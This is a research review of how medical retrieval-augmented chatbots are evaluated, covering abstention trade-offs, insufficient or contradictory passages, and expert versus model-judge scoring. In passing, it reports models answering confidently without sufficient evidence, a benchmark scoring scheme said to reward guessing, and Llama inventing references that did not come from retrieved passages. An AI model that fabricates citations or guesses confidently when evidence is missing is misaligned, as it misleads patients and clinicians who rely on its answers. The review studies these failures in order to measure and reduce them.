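The UKHSA and NICE benchmarks could not test whether a system declines to answer when it should. To test this, researchers remove the answer from the supplied text, surround the answer with other material, or supply text that contradicts itself. They then count the answers a model should not have given and the refusals it should not have made. Most changes that reduce one of these errors increase the other, so a team first has to decide how many unnecessary refusals it would accept to avoid one wrong answer.

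### When a refusal is the better choice

Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a refusal costs one unit and a wrong answer costs ten. An answer with a 6% chance of being wrong costs 0.6 units on average, so the system should give it. If the chance is 15%, the average cost is 1.5 units, and refusing is cheaper. The general rule is to answer only when:

probability of error × cost of a wrong answer < cost of a refusal

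The highest acceptable probability of error is the harm of a refusal divided by the harm of a wrong answer. The limit is 10% if a wrong answer is ten times as harmful as a refusal, and 1% if it is a hundred times as harmful.

No single limit on the chance of a wrong answer suits every question. If a chatbot gives the wrong opening hours for a clinic, someone wastes a journey, which might be three times as bad as having to phone and ask, so the limit is 33%. A wrong dose might be a hundred times as bad as a refusal, so its limit is 1%. Suppose the system gets one question of each kind and has a 5% chance of answering each wrongly. If a refusal counts as 1 unit of harm, a 1% limit for both questions makes the system refuse to give the opening hours, which causes 1 unit of harm instead of an expected 0.15. The system would give the dose if the limit for both were 33%, causing an expected 5 units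 of harm instead of 1.

The harm from a refusal also depends on what other help is available. Someone who has 48 hours to start the Carrow fever antibiotic could miss the deadline if the chatbot refuses on a Friday evening and nobody answers the phone until Monday.

Most benchmarks, including PubHealthBench, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal. This effectively sets the error limit at 100%, so a model gets its best score by always guessing. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Kalai and colleagues that blames this kind of reward for much of the confident guessing by language models. A benchmark could instead deduct points for wrong answers. To match an error limit of 10%, it would deduct nine points for each wrong answer, because nine correct answers and one wrong one would then score zero, the same as ten refusals.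 To match a limit of 1%, it would deduct 99 points.

### Passages that do not contain the answer

To apply the rule, a team needs to know how often its system answers wrongly when the search fails to find the answer. Joren and colleagues, whose definition of sufficient context appears in the first section, measured this at Google with general-knowledge questions. People labelled each set of passages as sufficient or insufficient to answer its question. The researchers deliberately made the task hard, so an insufficient passage often mentioned the person or place in the question without answering it. The table shows how five models from 2024 responded.

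| Model | Sufficient passages: correct | Refused | Wrong | Insufficient passages: correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

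When the retrieved passages were insufficient to answer a question, the models refused between half and three-quarters of the time. Of the answers they did give, 40% were wrong for GPT-4o and between 71% and 81% for the other models, far above even the 10% limit.

Four of the five models also exceeded the 10% limit even when the passages were sufficient, with 13 to 26% of their answers wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed within it, at just under 4%, but had the most unnecessary refusals. Better search alone would therefore not have made the other four safe enough for questions of this difficulty.

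The models also refused less often once they had any passages. The share of refusals fell from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Joren and colleagues suggest that any related text may make a model more confident. But part of the fall is desirable, because retrieval should reduce refusals when it finds the answer. Gemini's 100% matches its result on a set of questions about changing facts, and 77% of those questions had passages sufficient to answer them, so the model no longer had reason to refuse most of them.

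A newer model also answered too often when information was missing, although the test did not involve retrieval. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) used 100 multiple-choice medical exam questions, of which Claude Opus 4.8 normally answered 92 correctly. One version replaced the correct option with a statement that no other answer was correct. Another removed needed information and added the option "There is not enough information to answer this question". The prompt included a warning that one option might state that the answer or the information was missing. Claude Opus 4.8 chose that option for 82 questions in one version and 80 in the other, and picked a wrong medical answer for the rest. These error rates come from an exam format that encourages picking an answer, so a chatbot that writes free answers could do better or worse.

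### Whether more text makes refusals less likely

If related text makes models overconfident, letting them search more could produce more wrong answers. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* with 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions were about the future, rested on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), or left out a necessary detail, such as which Georgia the person meant. Nine models answered the questions from memory and then with up to ten Wikipedia searches each.

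On average across the nine models, search raised the share of correct answers to answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% and lowered the share of correct refusals from 54.7% to 47.7%. Most of that drop came from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, whose correct refusals fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. For the other eight, correct refusals fell only from 52.7% to 50.2% on average, while correct answers rose by nearly 13 percentage points.

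Even without search, the models correctly refused only 28% of the questions that lacked a necessary detail, and search reduced this to 22%. The low starting rate is a greater concern for health agencies than the drop, because people asking health questions often leave out their age, whether they are pregnant or the name of their medicine. The right response is usually to ask for the missing detail, which Xie and colleagues counted as a correct refusal.

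They also found that models refused more reliably when the search results contained negative evidence, meaning text that indicates the question has no answer. An agency could apply this by stating what its guidance leaves out. For example, if a page included the sentence "This page does not cover children under 12", the search could retrieve it when a parent asks about a six-year-old. Nobody appears to have tested this on health guidance.

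In *ClinTraceBench*, Wang, Zhao and Zhao (2026) varied how much text the model received. They turned the hospital records of 385 patients into dialogues covering several visits, then asked 1,500 questions about facts the records did not state. The correct reply was always that the information was insufficient.

| What the model received | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
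|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last visit only | 88% | 90% | 99% | 93% |
| Five retrieved visits | 77% | 71% | 92% | 79% |
| Full record | 70% | 70% | 91% | 75% |
| Full record as a table for each visit | 56% | 66% | 48% | 44% |
| No record | 36% | 69% | 0% | 20% |

All four models refused less often with the full record than with the last visit alone. A long record contains more dates, drugs and test results that a model could mistake for the missing fact. In most cases, models refused slightly more often when given five retrieved visits instead of the full record.

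With only the last visit, the models refused more often, but they also found only 12 to 16% of the laboratory results that the record did contain, compared with 78 to 84% with the full record. A system that always refused would score 100% on the unstated facts but would be useless. The percentages may not apply to a chatbot that searches leaflets, because these tests used patient records, and an unrecorded blood test is a different kind of gap from a missing piece of advice.

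The last row of the table looks odd, since a model with no record has good reason to refuse. Part of the explanation may be that the software missed some refusals. Without a record, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 1% on four-option questions, where guessing would score about 25%. It was apparently declining to choose, in words that the software did not count as a refusal.

Extra passages can also harm answers that a model would otherwise get right. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an on-device assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. In its tests, large models could already answer most of the questions without retrieval, so the retrieved text added little and interfered with their answers. The assistant itself uses a small model, which has learned less medical detail and depends on the passages. It has room for only three chunks, which may contain only part of a multi-step procedure. A model that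 follows the text closely then presents the partial procedure as complete, even though the corpus contains relevant text for 96.5% of the questions.

### Falling back on the model's own knowledge

A system that finds nothing useful can also answer from its training and tell the user so. *The Effectiveness of a Custom AI Chatbot for Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (Kelly, Noctor and colleagues, 2025) tested such a chatbot in Ireland. The chatbot used GPT-4o mini and three documents, one for patients and two for professionals. Its prompt limited it to the documents and instructed it to admit when it did not know something. But the prompt also allowed answers from general knowledge, provided the chatbot added that it could not be certain they were clinically valid.

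Two diabetes specialists judged its answers to 44 common questions. The chatbot did not refuse any of them.

| Source given by the chatbot | Fully appropriate | Partly appropriate | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The documents (32 answers) | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| General knowledge (12 answers) | 6 | 5 | 1 |

Half of the answers from general knowledge had some fault, compared with 6% of those from the documents. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.003, Fisher's exact test), but the questions the documents did not cover may also have been harder.

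The inappropriate answer was about whether an artificial pancreas is the same as an insulin pump. The four retrieved chunks covered insulin injections, end-of-life care and other topics, so the model answered from its training data, which was out of date. It described the two devices as clearly different, but the specialists noted that most insulin pumps now work as a kind of artificial pancreas. One of the partly appropriate answers linked diabetes to memory problems without mentioning that these problems affect few people and take many years to develop.

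Whether these 12 questions should have received refusals depends on what counts as an error. The error rate is 8%, just within the 10% limit, if only the inappropriate answer counts, but 50% if the partly appropriate answers count too. With so few answers, the 8% is also very uncertain (95% confidence interval from below 1% to 38%). This sample is not enough to justify allowing such answers for doses.

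The disclaimer reduces the harm only if people read it and act on it, and the study did not test whether they do. The disclaimers did help the chatbot's builders, because each one marks a possible gap in the documents. Kelly and colleagues propose collecting the questions that led to a disclaimer so that health educators can add the missing advice. Someone would first have to search the documents by hand, because some of the advice may be there but the chatbot's search missed it. For example, one of the 12 questions was whether people with diabetes need to stop smoking, a subject that diabetes leaflets often cover.

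### Contradictory and outdated passages

A search can also return conflicting answers, such as both the old and the current time limit for the Carrow fever antibiotic. The model then has to choose one, combine them or point out the conflict.

*Contradictions in Context* (Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of contradictory medical passages. The test took six standard questions about each of 1,476 medicines, such as what side effects the medicine has, from the Australian regulator's consumer leaflets. For each question, the system collected up to 20 research abstracts published between 1975 and 2025, and software scored how strongly each abstract contradicted the others. Five models answered from the five best-matching abstracts, the five most contradictory or the five least contradictory.

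Javadi and colleagues report that contradictory abstracts lowered the average score by 18.2%, but their results table shows a fall of about 12%. Most of that fall was probably not due to contradiction, because even the least contradictory abstracts led to scores about 9% lower than the best-matching ones did. The fairest comparison is between the most and the least contradictory abstracts, where the difference was about 4%.

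The system chose the best-matching abstracts for their relevance, and its ranking formula also favoured newer publications. Either of these other advantages could account for better answers.

The score counts only the words that an answer shares with the regulator's leaflet, so an answer with the wrong dose could still score well. The study also does not report accuracy by the age of the abstracts, so it does not measure the harm done by outdated text. A more direct test would give a model the current and an outdated version of the same leaflet, first with their dates and then without, and count how often it used the current one.

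The diabetes study contains a small example of outdated guidance. The specialists approved an answer about how often to see a doctor, but noted that it was appropriate for the time when the document was written. The chatbot had correctly cited two professional guides, from 2016 and 2017. In the results table, this answer is one of the 30 fully appropriate answers from the documents. Checking the citation or the passage would not have found the problem, because both checks confirm only that the text supports the answer.

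### Misspelled, spoken and out-of-scope questions

Sometimes the retrieved text lacks the answer only because the system misinterpreted the question. *Evaluating Robustness in LLM-based Medical Chatbots* (Kumar, Reddy and Reddy, 2025) tested a chatbot for community health workers in India. Public health specialists wrote 509 questions from government training manuals, so the corpus contained every answer. Software then produced about 48,000 altered versions by adding typing errors, splitting words in two, replacing words with similar-sounding ones, or rewording the whole question. The prompt instructed the model to answer only if the retrieved text contained the answer, and otherwise to give a fixed refusal.

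| Change to the question | Extra refusals, GPT-4o-mini | Extra refusals, four smaller models | Fall in recall at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-sounding words | 27% | 22 to 26% | 8 points |
| Typing errors | 17 to 21% | 11 to 16% | 4 to 7 points |
| Words split in two | 11% | 6 to 8% | 5 points |
| Misspelled medical term | 9% | 7 to 9% | 6 points |
| Rewording | 8% | 1 to 4% | 5 points |

The paper does not make clear whether the extra refusals are given in percentage points or as relative increases. If they are in points, most of the extra refusals for typing errors and similar-sounding words occurred even though the search still found the right page. In those cases, the language model failed to connect the garbled question with the retrieved text. Some test questions were far more garbled than real ones, because the software altered up to 100% of the words. The result for a single misspelled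 medical term is probably closer to ordinary use.

For GPT-4o-mini, the errors mostly turned answers into refusals rather than wrong answers. When it did answer the altered questions, its replies agreed with the specialists' answers as closely as its replies to the original questions did, scoring 0.73 out of 1 in both cases. The smaller models' scores fell slightly. By the cost rule, refusals are less harmful than wrong answers, and an agency may be able to prevent these refusals cheaply. Kumar and colleagues suggest correcting the spelling before the search, but they did not test this.

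Health workers also asked questions aloud in Hindi, which speech recognition software transcribed. This increased refusals by 4 to 8%, depending on the model. Most of the transcription errors were in medical words, such as "chlorostem" for "colostrum" (the first breast milk) and "X physia" for "asphyxia". A general spelling corrector might not recover these, so the agency would need one that covers the vocabulary of its own guidance.

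The opposite test used 533 questions whose answers were not in the corpus, on subjects such as sport, banking and politics. GPT-4o-mini refused all but one. Among the smaller models, Llama 3.2 3B refused 95% and Qwen2.5 3B refused 93%. Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B had the same instruction but refused only 72% and 71%.

Even the near-perfect result is weak evidence about the most important questions, those for which the retrieved text looks like an answer but isn't one. None of the 533 questions was like this. A question about football retrieves nothing that resembles an answer, so the model can easily detect the mismatch. But if a parent asks for a child's dose and the corpus covers only adults, the system will retrieve a passage about the right disease and drug that gives an adult dose. An agency could write its own test questions by taking ones that the guidance answers and changing the age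 group, country or drug.

### How prompts and training change the two errors

A team can make a system refuse more often or answer more often, and can use the cost rule to judge whether the change is worthwhile. The easiest way to make the change is to edit the prompt. Liang and colleagues used about 2,900 questions from mathematics, medicine and other fields to compare prompting with several kinds of training. They tested a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, without retrieval.

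| Version of the model | Answerable: correct | Answerable: refused | Answerable: wrong | Unanswerable: answered anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.8% | 18.8% | 32.4% | 90.6% |
| Five example questions in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 26.4% | 40.8% |
| Trained on written examples | 55.4% | 17.3% | 27.3% | 48.1% |
| Also trained by reward, with a penalty for unneeded refusals | 57.2% | 20.4% | 22.4% | 31.9% |
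| The same without the penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 17.7% | 17.6% |

Adding five example questions to the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, more than halved the share of unanswerable questions that the model answered. Unneeded refusals rose by about four percentage points. The method helped larger models much less. Correct refusals rose from 56.9% to 66.2% for a model with 32 billion parameters and fell slightly for one with 7 billion. The agency therefore needs to test its prompt again when it changes models, even if the prompt worked well with the previous one.

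The last two rows of the table show how much the results depend on the scoring used in training. Both versions received a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. One also lost a point for each unneeded refusal, so such a refusal scored worse than a wrong answer. Liang and colleagues prefer this version because it answers more questions correctly.

A health service would reach the opposite conclusion. If a refusal counts as 1 point of harm and a wrong answer as 10, the version with the penalty scores 244 points on 100 answerable questions (22.4 × 10 + 20.4), and the more cautious version, without the penalty, scores 213. The more cautious version does less harm on answerable questions whenever a wrong answer is more than about 3.4 times as harmful as a refusal, and it also does less harm on unanswerable ones. But refusing all 100 questions would score only 100 points, so with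 these weights neither version should be answering questions this hard.

Training a model to refuse can also make it refuse less often. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions with retrieved passages, and replaced the answer with "I don't know" in 400 cases where the passages were insufficient. On one set of questions, refusals fell from 9.2% to 2.0% and wrong answers rose from 44.2% to 56.8%. The choice of training examples may explain this. About 56% of the questions in that set had insufficient passages. If the same was true of the 2,000 training questions, about 1,120 had insufficient passages, and about 720 of those still taught the model to answer without enough evidence, compared with 400 that taught it to refuse.

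A model may notice that information is missing and still answer. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, read the reasoning that models produce before answering. After training with rewards, one model refused 63.6% of the questions with missing information, up from 21.1%. Its reasoning mentioned the missing information in 77.8% of them, so it noticed the gap but still answered for at least 14% of the questions. The team then trained models to state first whether a question was answerable and to stop if it was not. After this training, the models refused nearly every time they noticed a gap.

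### Score thresholds and evidence checks

Few agencies will train their own model, but they can add a test between the search and the answer. In the simplest test, the system refuses if the similarity between the question and the best-matching chunk is below a threshold. Kelly and colleagues suggest this for the diabetes chatbot but did not try it. They did rank their 44 questions by this similarity, which allows a rough estimate of the threshold's effect.

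In this small sample, a similarity threshold at the midpoint of the ranking would have stopped eight of the 12 answers from general knowledge, but also 14 of the 32 answers (44%) that came from the documents. At least 12 of those 14 were fully appropriate. Two of the three questions with the lowest similarity, about flu vaccination and a common blood test, received good answers from the documents.

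A similarity score measures whether a passage is on the same subject as the question, but a passage can be on the same subject without containing the answer. To catch this, an evidence check has a language model read the question and the passages and decide whether the passages are sufficient to answer it. Joren and colleagues tested several such checks on 115 pairs of questions and passages that people had labelled. The counts in this table are derived from their published precision and recall.

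| Model used for the check | Sufficient passages wrongly rejected | Insufficient passages wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one example | 4 of 62 (6%) | 4 of 53 (8%) |
| FLAMe, a smaller and cheaper model | 4 of 62 (6%) | 10 of 53 (19%) |

When asked separately whether a passage was sufficient to answer a question, Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected 92% of the insufficient passages. When asked to answer questions of this kind, the same model refused only half of those with insufficient passages. Making the judgement a separate step therefore seems to help a great deal, but it requires another model call for every question.

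A system that refused whenever the check found the passages insufficient would lose some correct answers, since GPT-4o was right on 23% of those questions. Joren and colleagues therefore used a simple statistical model to combine the check's result with the language model's own estimate of its chance of being right. The system refused when the combined score fell below a cutoff. Compared with using the estimate alone, this raised accuracy on the questions the system answered by 2 to 10% in the better cases. Adding the check did not help Gemma 2 27B on the hardest set of questions.

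A health agency could adjust the cutoff to suit the question, with a strict one for doses and a looser one for opening hours, as the cost rule requires. To choose the cutoffs, it would need questions from its own corpus with known answers, because a score that corresponds to a 10% error rate on general knowledge may correspond to a different rate on health guidance. Confirming an error rate below 1% would take several hundred questions, even if the system made no mistakes on them.

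An evidence check also misses some problems that matter for health guidance. It would accept the outdated Carrow fever leaflet. It would probably also accept a chunk that gives the antibiotic instruction but omits the exception for pregnancy, because nothing in the chunk indicates that an exception exists.

After a failed check, a system can search again instead of refusing. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google system that breaks a complicated question into parts and keeps searching until it has sufficient text. This could prevent some unneeded refusals caused by a poor first search. But if the corpus does not contain the answer, each further search adds more related text to the prompt, and the system still needs a stopping point.

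## Expert review, and how well automatic scoring matches it

Many of the scores in the previous sections came from software that checked multiple-choice letters or counted shared words, or from a model judge. Experts can find faults that such scores miss, but their time is expensive, so most expert reviews cover few questions. One much larger review traced each question from the search to the finished answer, which helps show where faults begin. Expert ratings are also the main standard for checking automatic scores, with mixed results so far.

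### The largest expert review

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 medical professionals assess GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, each with and without retrieval. Half of the 200 questions came from patients on an online consultation service, and half were in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each question had a list of "must-have" statements, the facts that a correct answer needs. The medical professionals made 80,502 judgements.

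| What the annotators judged | Judgements |
|---|---|
| Whether a retrieved passage supported a must-have statement | 30,800 |
| Whether a reference in an answer came from a particular retrieved passage | 26,032 |
| Whether a statement in an answer was true | 15,970 |
| Whether an answer contained a must-have statement | 7,700 |

About 70% of the judgements concern passages and references. The comparison of answers with and without retrieval uses 200 questions per model, which is large for an expert review but far smaller than readers might assume from the headline number.

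The system searched a large collection that included research articles, Wikipedia, medical textbooks and clinical guidelines, and passed the top 16 passages to the model. A passage counted as relevant if it at least partly supported one or more must-have statements.

| Search result | Patient questions | Exam-style questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages that were relevant | 28% | 15% | 22% |
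| Questions with no relevant passage in the top 16 | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Must-have statements that the passages supported | 40% | 26% | 33% |

The models were also poor at picking out the useful passages. GPT-4o cited an average of 4.4 retrieved passages per answer, of which 1.8 (41%) were relevant. Llama cited 2.8, of which 1.2 (43%) were relevant. Both rates are about twice the 22% expected from choosing at random. GPT-4o cited 49% of the relevant passages it received, and Llama cited 28%. These last two figures may exaggerate the problem, because an answer needs only one citation when several passages support the same fact.

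Llama also made up many references. Of its references, 38% did not come from the retrieved passages, and the team could not confirm the existence of 77% of those.

Both models did slightly worse with retrieval on every measure.

| Measure | Change for GPT-4o | Change for Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with no factual error | −6.0 points | −1.0 |
| Individual statements that were true | −1.6 | −1.9 |
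| Answers containing every must-have statement | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Must-have statements included | −0.4 | −5.4 |

The largest change was a drop from 68% to 62% of GPT-4o's answers, or 12 answers out of 200. A test that treats the two sets of answers as independent gives a p-value of about 0.2, so the drop could be due to chance. A test that paired the answers by question might be more sensitive. The results are stronger evidence that retrieval didn't help than that it did harm.

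The team's examples show how a retrieved passage can mislead a model. Without retrieval, GPT-4o correctly judged a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL to be normal for the patient in the question. With retrieval, it called the level abnormal, apparently because a passage gave an upper limit of 25 ng/mL that did not apply to that patient. Asked how long this year's flu usually lasts, both models described the length of the illness without retrieval but the length of the flu season with it. Asked whether poison ivy is contagious, Llama described the comic-book character Poison Ivy.

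A corpus of official guidance would not contain comic-book characters, but it could easily cause the other two mistakes. It might give different normal ranges for different groups of patients, or describe flu seasons for professionals and flu symptoms for the public.

The choice of search model may also have contributed to the poor results. Kim and colleagues used MedCPT because it was the most common in earlier medical studies, but on its own it was the weakest embedding model in the UKHSA test. They also tried BM25 and a newer embedding model on multiple-choice questions, and neither was consistently better, so replacing the search model would probably not have been enough for this collection.

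### Two repairs

The team then tried to improve the system by training a version of Llama 3.1 8B on the annotators' labels to filter out irrelevant passages. They also had the model write a draft answer and used it as the search query, since a draft often contains medical terms that the question lacks. On one set of exam questions, searching with the draft answer raised the share of retrieved passages that the filter classified as relevant from 13% to 32%.

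With both methods together, Llama scored up to 12.0 percentage points higher than without retrieval on MedMCQA and up to 8.2 points higher on MedXpertQA, both sets of multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on the same sets, but nothing on three easier sets where it already scored well. These gains are the best among six values of k, so they are somewhat optimistic.

Much of the largest gain came from plain retrieval, which raised Llama's MedMCQA score from 52.8% to 62.0% with 32 passages. The two methods together raised it to 64.8%. The methods made a larger difference on MedQA, where plain retrieval had lowered Llama's score at every value of k. The repaired system scored up to 76.2% on MedQA, compared with 67.2% without retrieval.

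No experts reviewed free answers from the repaired system. Filtering passages and searching with a draft answer both carry risks for health guidance. The trained filter kept only 66% of the relevant passages, so it could easily discard the one that contains an exception. GPT-4o, used as a filter without special training, kept 32%. Searching with a draft answer could also reinforce a mistake. If the draft gives five days as the time limit for the Carrow fever antibiotic, the search may favour the outdated leaflet that gives the same limit.

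### Whether the search or the model is at fault

Kim and colleagues compared how often the answers included a must-have statement according to what happened to the evidence for it.

| Evidence for the statement | GPT-4o, without and with retrieval | Llama 3.1 8B, without and with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 68.2% → 71.7% | 50.5% → 56.9% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 65.3% → 60.6% | 57.2% → 56.0% |
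| Not retrieved | 64.2% → 62.1% | 51.3% → 44.8% |

The search was the larger problem, since it found no support for two-thirds of the must-have statements. GPT-4o still included 62% of those unsupported statements, presumably drawing on its training data. Llama included fewer of them with retrieval than without, which suggests that the irrelevant passages kept it from using facts learned in training.

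The difference between cited and uncited evidence is harder to interpret. A model that includes a statement is more likely to cite the passage that supports it, so some of the difference would appear even if the passages had no effect on the answers.

A German study of a much smaller corpus also found that most wrong answers began with a failed search. In *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025) used two guidelines, one on stroke and one on narrowed neck arteries. They split these into 770 chunks and gave each model the top five for each question. Two specialists rated the answers to 85 questions without knowing which model had written which answer.

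| Model | Correct | Inaccurate | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini without retrieval | 17 (20%) | 40 (47%) | 28 (33%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 49 (58%) | 23 (27%) | 13 (15%) |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 48 (56%) | 22 (26%) | 15 (18%) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 55 (65%) | 17 (20%) | 13 (15%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 (71%) | 16 (19%) | 9 (11%) |

Retrieval nearly tripled the number of correct answers from GPT-4o mini. One author examined the 50 wrong answers that the four models gave with retrieval and attributed 40 (80%) to failed retrieval, eight (16%) to the model's reasoning and two (4%) to badly phrased questions. In one reasoning error, a model misread the age limits for an operation that relieves pressure on the brain.

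The 80% probably overstates how much a better search method could fix. The retrieval category included unreadable tables, which are a fault of document preparation. All four models received the same chunks for each question, so one failed search could produce four wrong answers. Each model had 8 to 11 wrong answers in this category, many possibly to the same questions. The author also did not trace the causes of the 78 inaccurate answers, many of which may have been incomplete because the model left out something it had received.

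The share of wrong answers caused by failed searches also depends on how often the search finds the needed chunk. Suppose a model answers wrongly 40% of the time when the chunk is missing and 5% of the time when it is present. The embedding model in the German study found the needed chunk for about 75% of a separate set of test questions. At that rate, 100 questions would produce 10 wrong answers after failed searches and 3.75 after successful ones, so failed searches would account for 73% of the errors. If the search found the chunk 99% of the time, as in the best UKHSA and NICE tests, they would account for only 7%.

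An agency therefore can't rely on a published study to tell what share of its own system's faulty answers come from search errors. It could measure that share by adding the right passage to the prompt by hand for each faulty answer and running the model again. If the answer becomes correct, the fault was in the search or the documents; otherwise, it was in the model or its instructions.

Retrieval sometimes fails because the corpus lacks the answer. In the HIV study described earlier, retrieval slightly lowered the scores of two models. Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues repeated the analysis after excluding questions where the models had reported that the guideline excerpts lacked the answer. Retrieval then improved Llama 3.1 8B's scores on complex questions but still lowered them on simple ones.

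Few teams collect the evidence needed to separate these causes. In *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues reviewed 157 health studies published or posted between January 2024 and May 2026. Only 47 (30%) tested the search separately from the final answer.

### How Cohen's kappa measures agreement

Before relying on a model judge, a team needs to know how closely its marks match a human reviewer's. The percentage of matching marks can be misleading, because two graders who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither can recognise a bad answer. In the following invented example, a reviewer and a model judge mark the same 100 answers.

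| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer passes | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Reviewer fails | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 84 answers. If both had handed out their marks at random, with 90 passes each, they would have agreed on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa measures how far the real agreement exceeds this chance level, as a share of the greatest possible excess:

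kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The low value reflects a serious weakness, since the judge passed eight of the ten answers that the reviewer failed.

Kappa also depends on how common bad answers are. If the reviewer and the judge had each failed half the answers and still agreed on 84, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.68.

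### How well model judges match reviewers

For the UKHSA follow-up, two human reviewers marked the same 100 answers, and Feldman and colleagues compared the reviewers' marks with those of the model judge, GPT-OSS-120B.

| Criterion | Kappa between the two reviewers | Judge and reviewer 1 | Judge and reviewer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Completeness | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
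| Factual consistency | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Clarity | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

On faithfulness, the automatic judge's scores matched each reviewer's about as closely as the reviewers' scores matched each other. The judge can therefore reasonably substitute for a reviewer in scoring faithfulness as the team defined it. Its agreement with the reviewers on completeness was somewhat lower but still useful.

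The judge's main weakness was factual consistency, which covers whether the parts of an answer that draw on the guidance are accurate and keep its meaning. An answer that changed "within 48 hours of the ill person's first symptoms" to "within 48 hours of contact" would fail this criterion. The 95% confidence intervals for the judge's agreement with each reviewer both include zero, so the agreement could have been no better than chance. The study's large set of automatic scores therefore cannot show how often the models distorted the guidance.

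In the 80,502-judgement study, pairs of annotators also agreed least on whether statements were true. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was 0.51 for truth and 0.74 for completeness. Kim and colleagues suggest that clinicians' judgements of truth vary with their knowledge and experience. A team could raise agreement by giving reviewers the exact guidance and a list of errors to look for, and should do this before attributing every disagreement to errors by the judge.

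Model judges are much better at some tasks than others. *ASTRID* (He, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models as judges of a telephone assistant for patients recovering from cataract surgery, and compared the models' labels with those of human annotators.

| Judge | Correct on whether the assistant refused appropriately | Correct on whether the retrieved text was relevant | Correct on faithfulness |
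|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95% | 87% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 86% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91% | 81% | 72% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90% | 52% | 39% |

Even the small Llama model judged refusals well, so an agency could monitor them cheaply. Faithfulness was harder to judge for all eight models, which date from 2023 to early 2025. Faithfulness scores also depend heavily on how faithfulness is defined. Standard methods split an answer into statements and can penalise "I'm sorry to hear that" because no document supports it. He et al. left out sentences that contain no information. When people scored answers using this definition, their scores had a correlation of 0.90 with human impressions of faithfulness, compared with 0.57 for the standard definition.

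Results from an unchecked automated judge need more caution, because the judge may not recognise made-up content reliably. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* used such a judge and reports that retrieval cut made-up content from 42% to 4% on questions about a German guideline for jaw and facial surgery. This is far more encouraging than the result of the 80,502-judgement study, but a single guideline is also much easier to search than millions of articles.

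Many studies don't provide enough information to assess their graders. In the review by Zhao and colleagues, 94 studies used human raters, but only 26 (28%) reported how well the raters agreed. Of the 41 studies that used a model judge, 15 (37%) reported any steps to control its biases.

### Why similarity scores miss dangerous mistakes

Some studies avoid judges by measuring how closely an answer resembles one written by an expert. BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR count shared words and phrases, while other scores compare embeddings. In the 2024 hepatitis C experiment, Kresevic and colleagues calculated four such scores for the same answers the specialists had marked.

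| What GPT-4 Turbo received | Accurate, according to specialists | BLEU | ROUGE | METEOR | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 43% | 0.025 | 0.201 | 0.308 | 0.939 |
| Guideline as plain text | 67% | 0.095 | 0.334 | 0.417 | 0.954 |
| Cleaned text, tables as CSV files | 78% | 0.111 | 0.347 | 0.429 | 0.956 |
| Consistent structure, tables as lists | 90% | 0.101 | 0.336 | 0.408 | 0.956 |
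| The same, with reading instructions | 99% | 0.140 | 0.345 | 0.428 | 0.957 |
| The same, with example answers | 99% | 0.124 | 0.359 | 0.421 | 0.958 |

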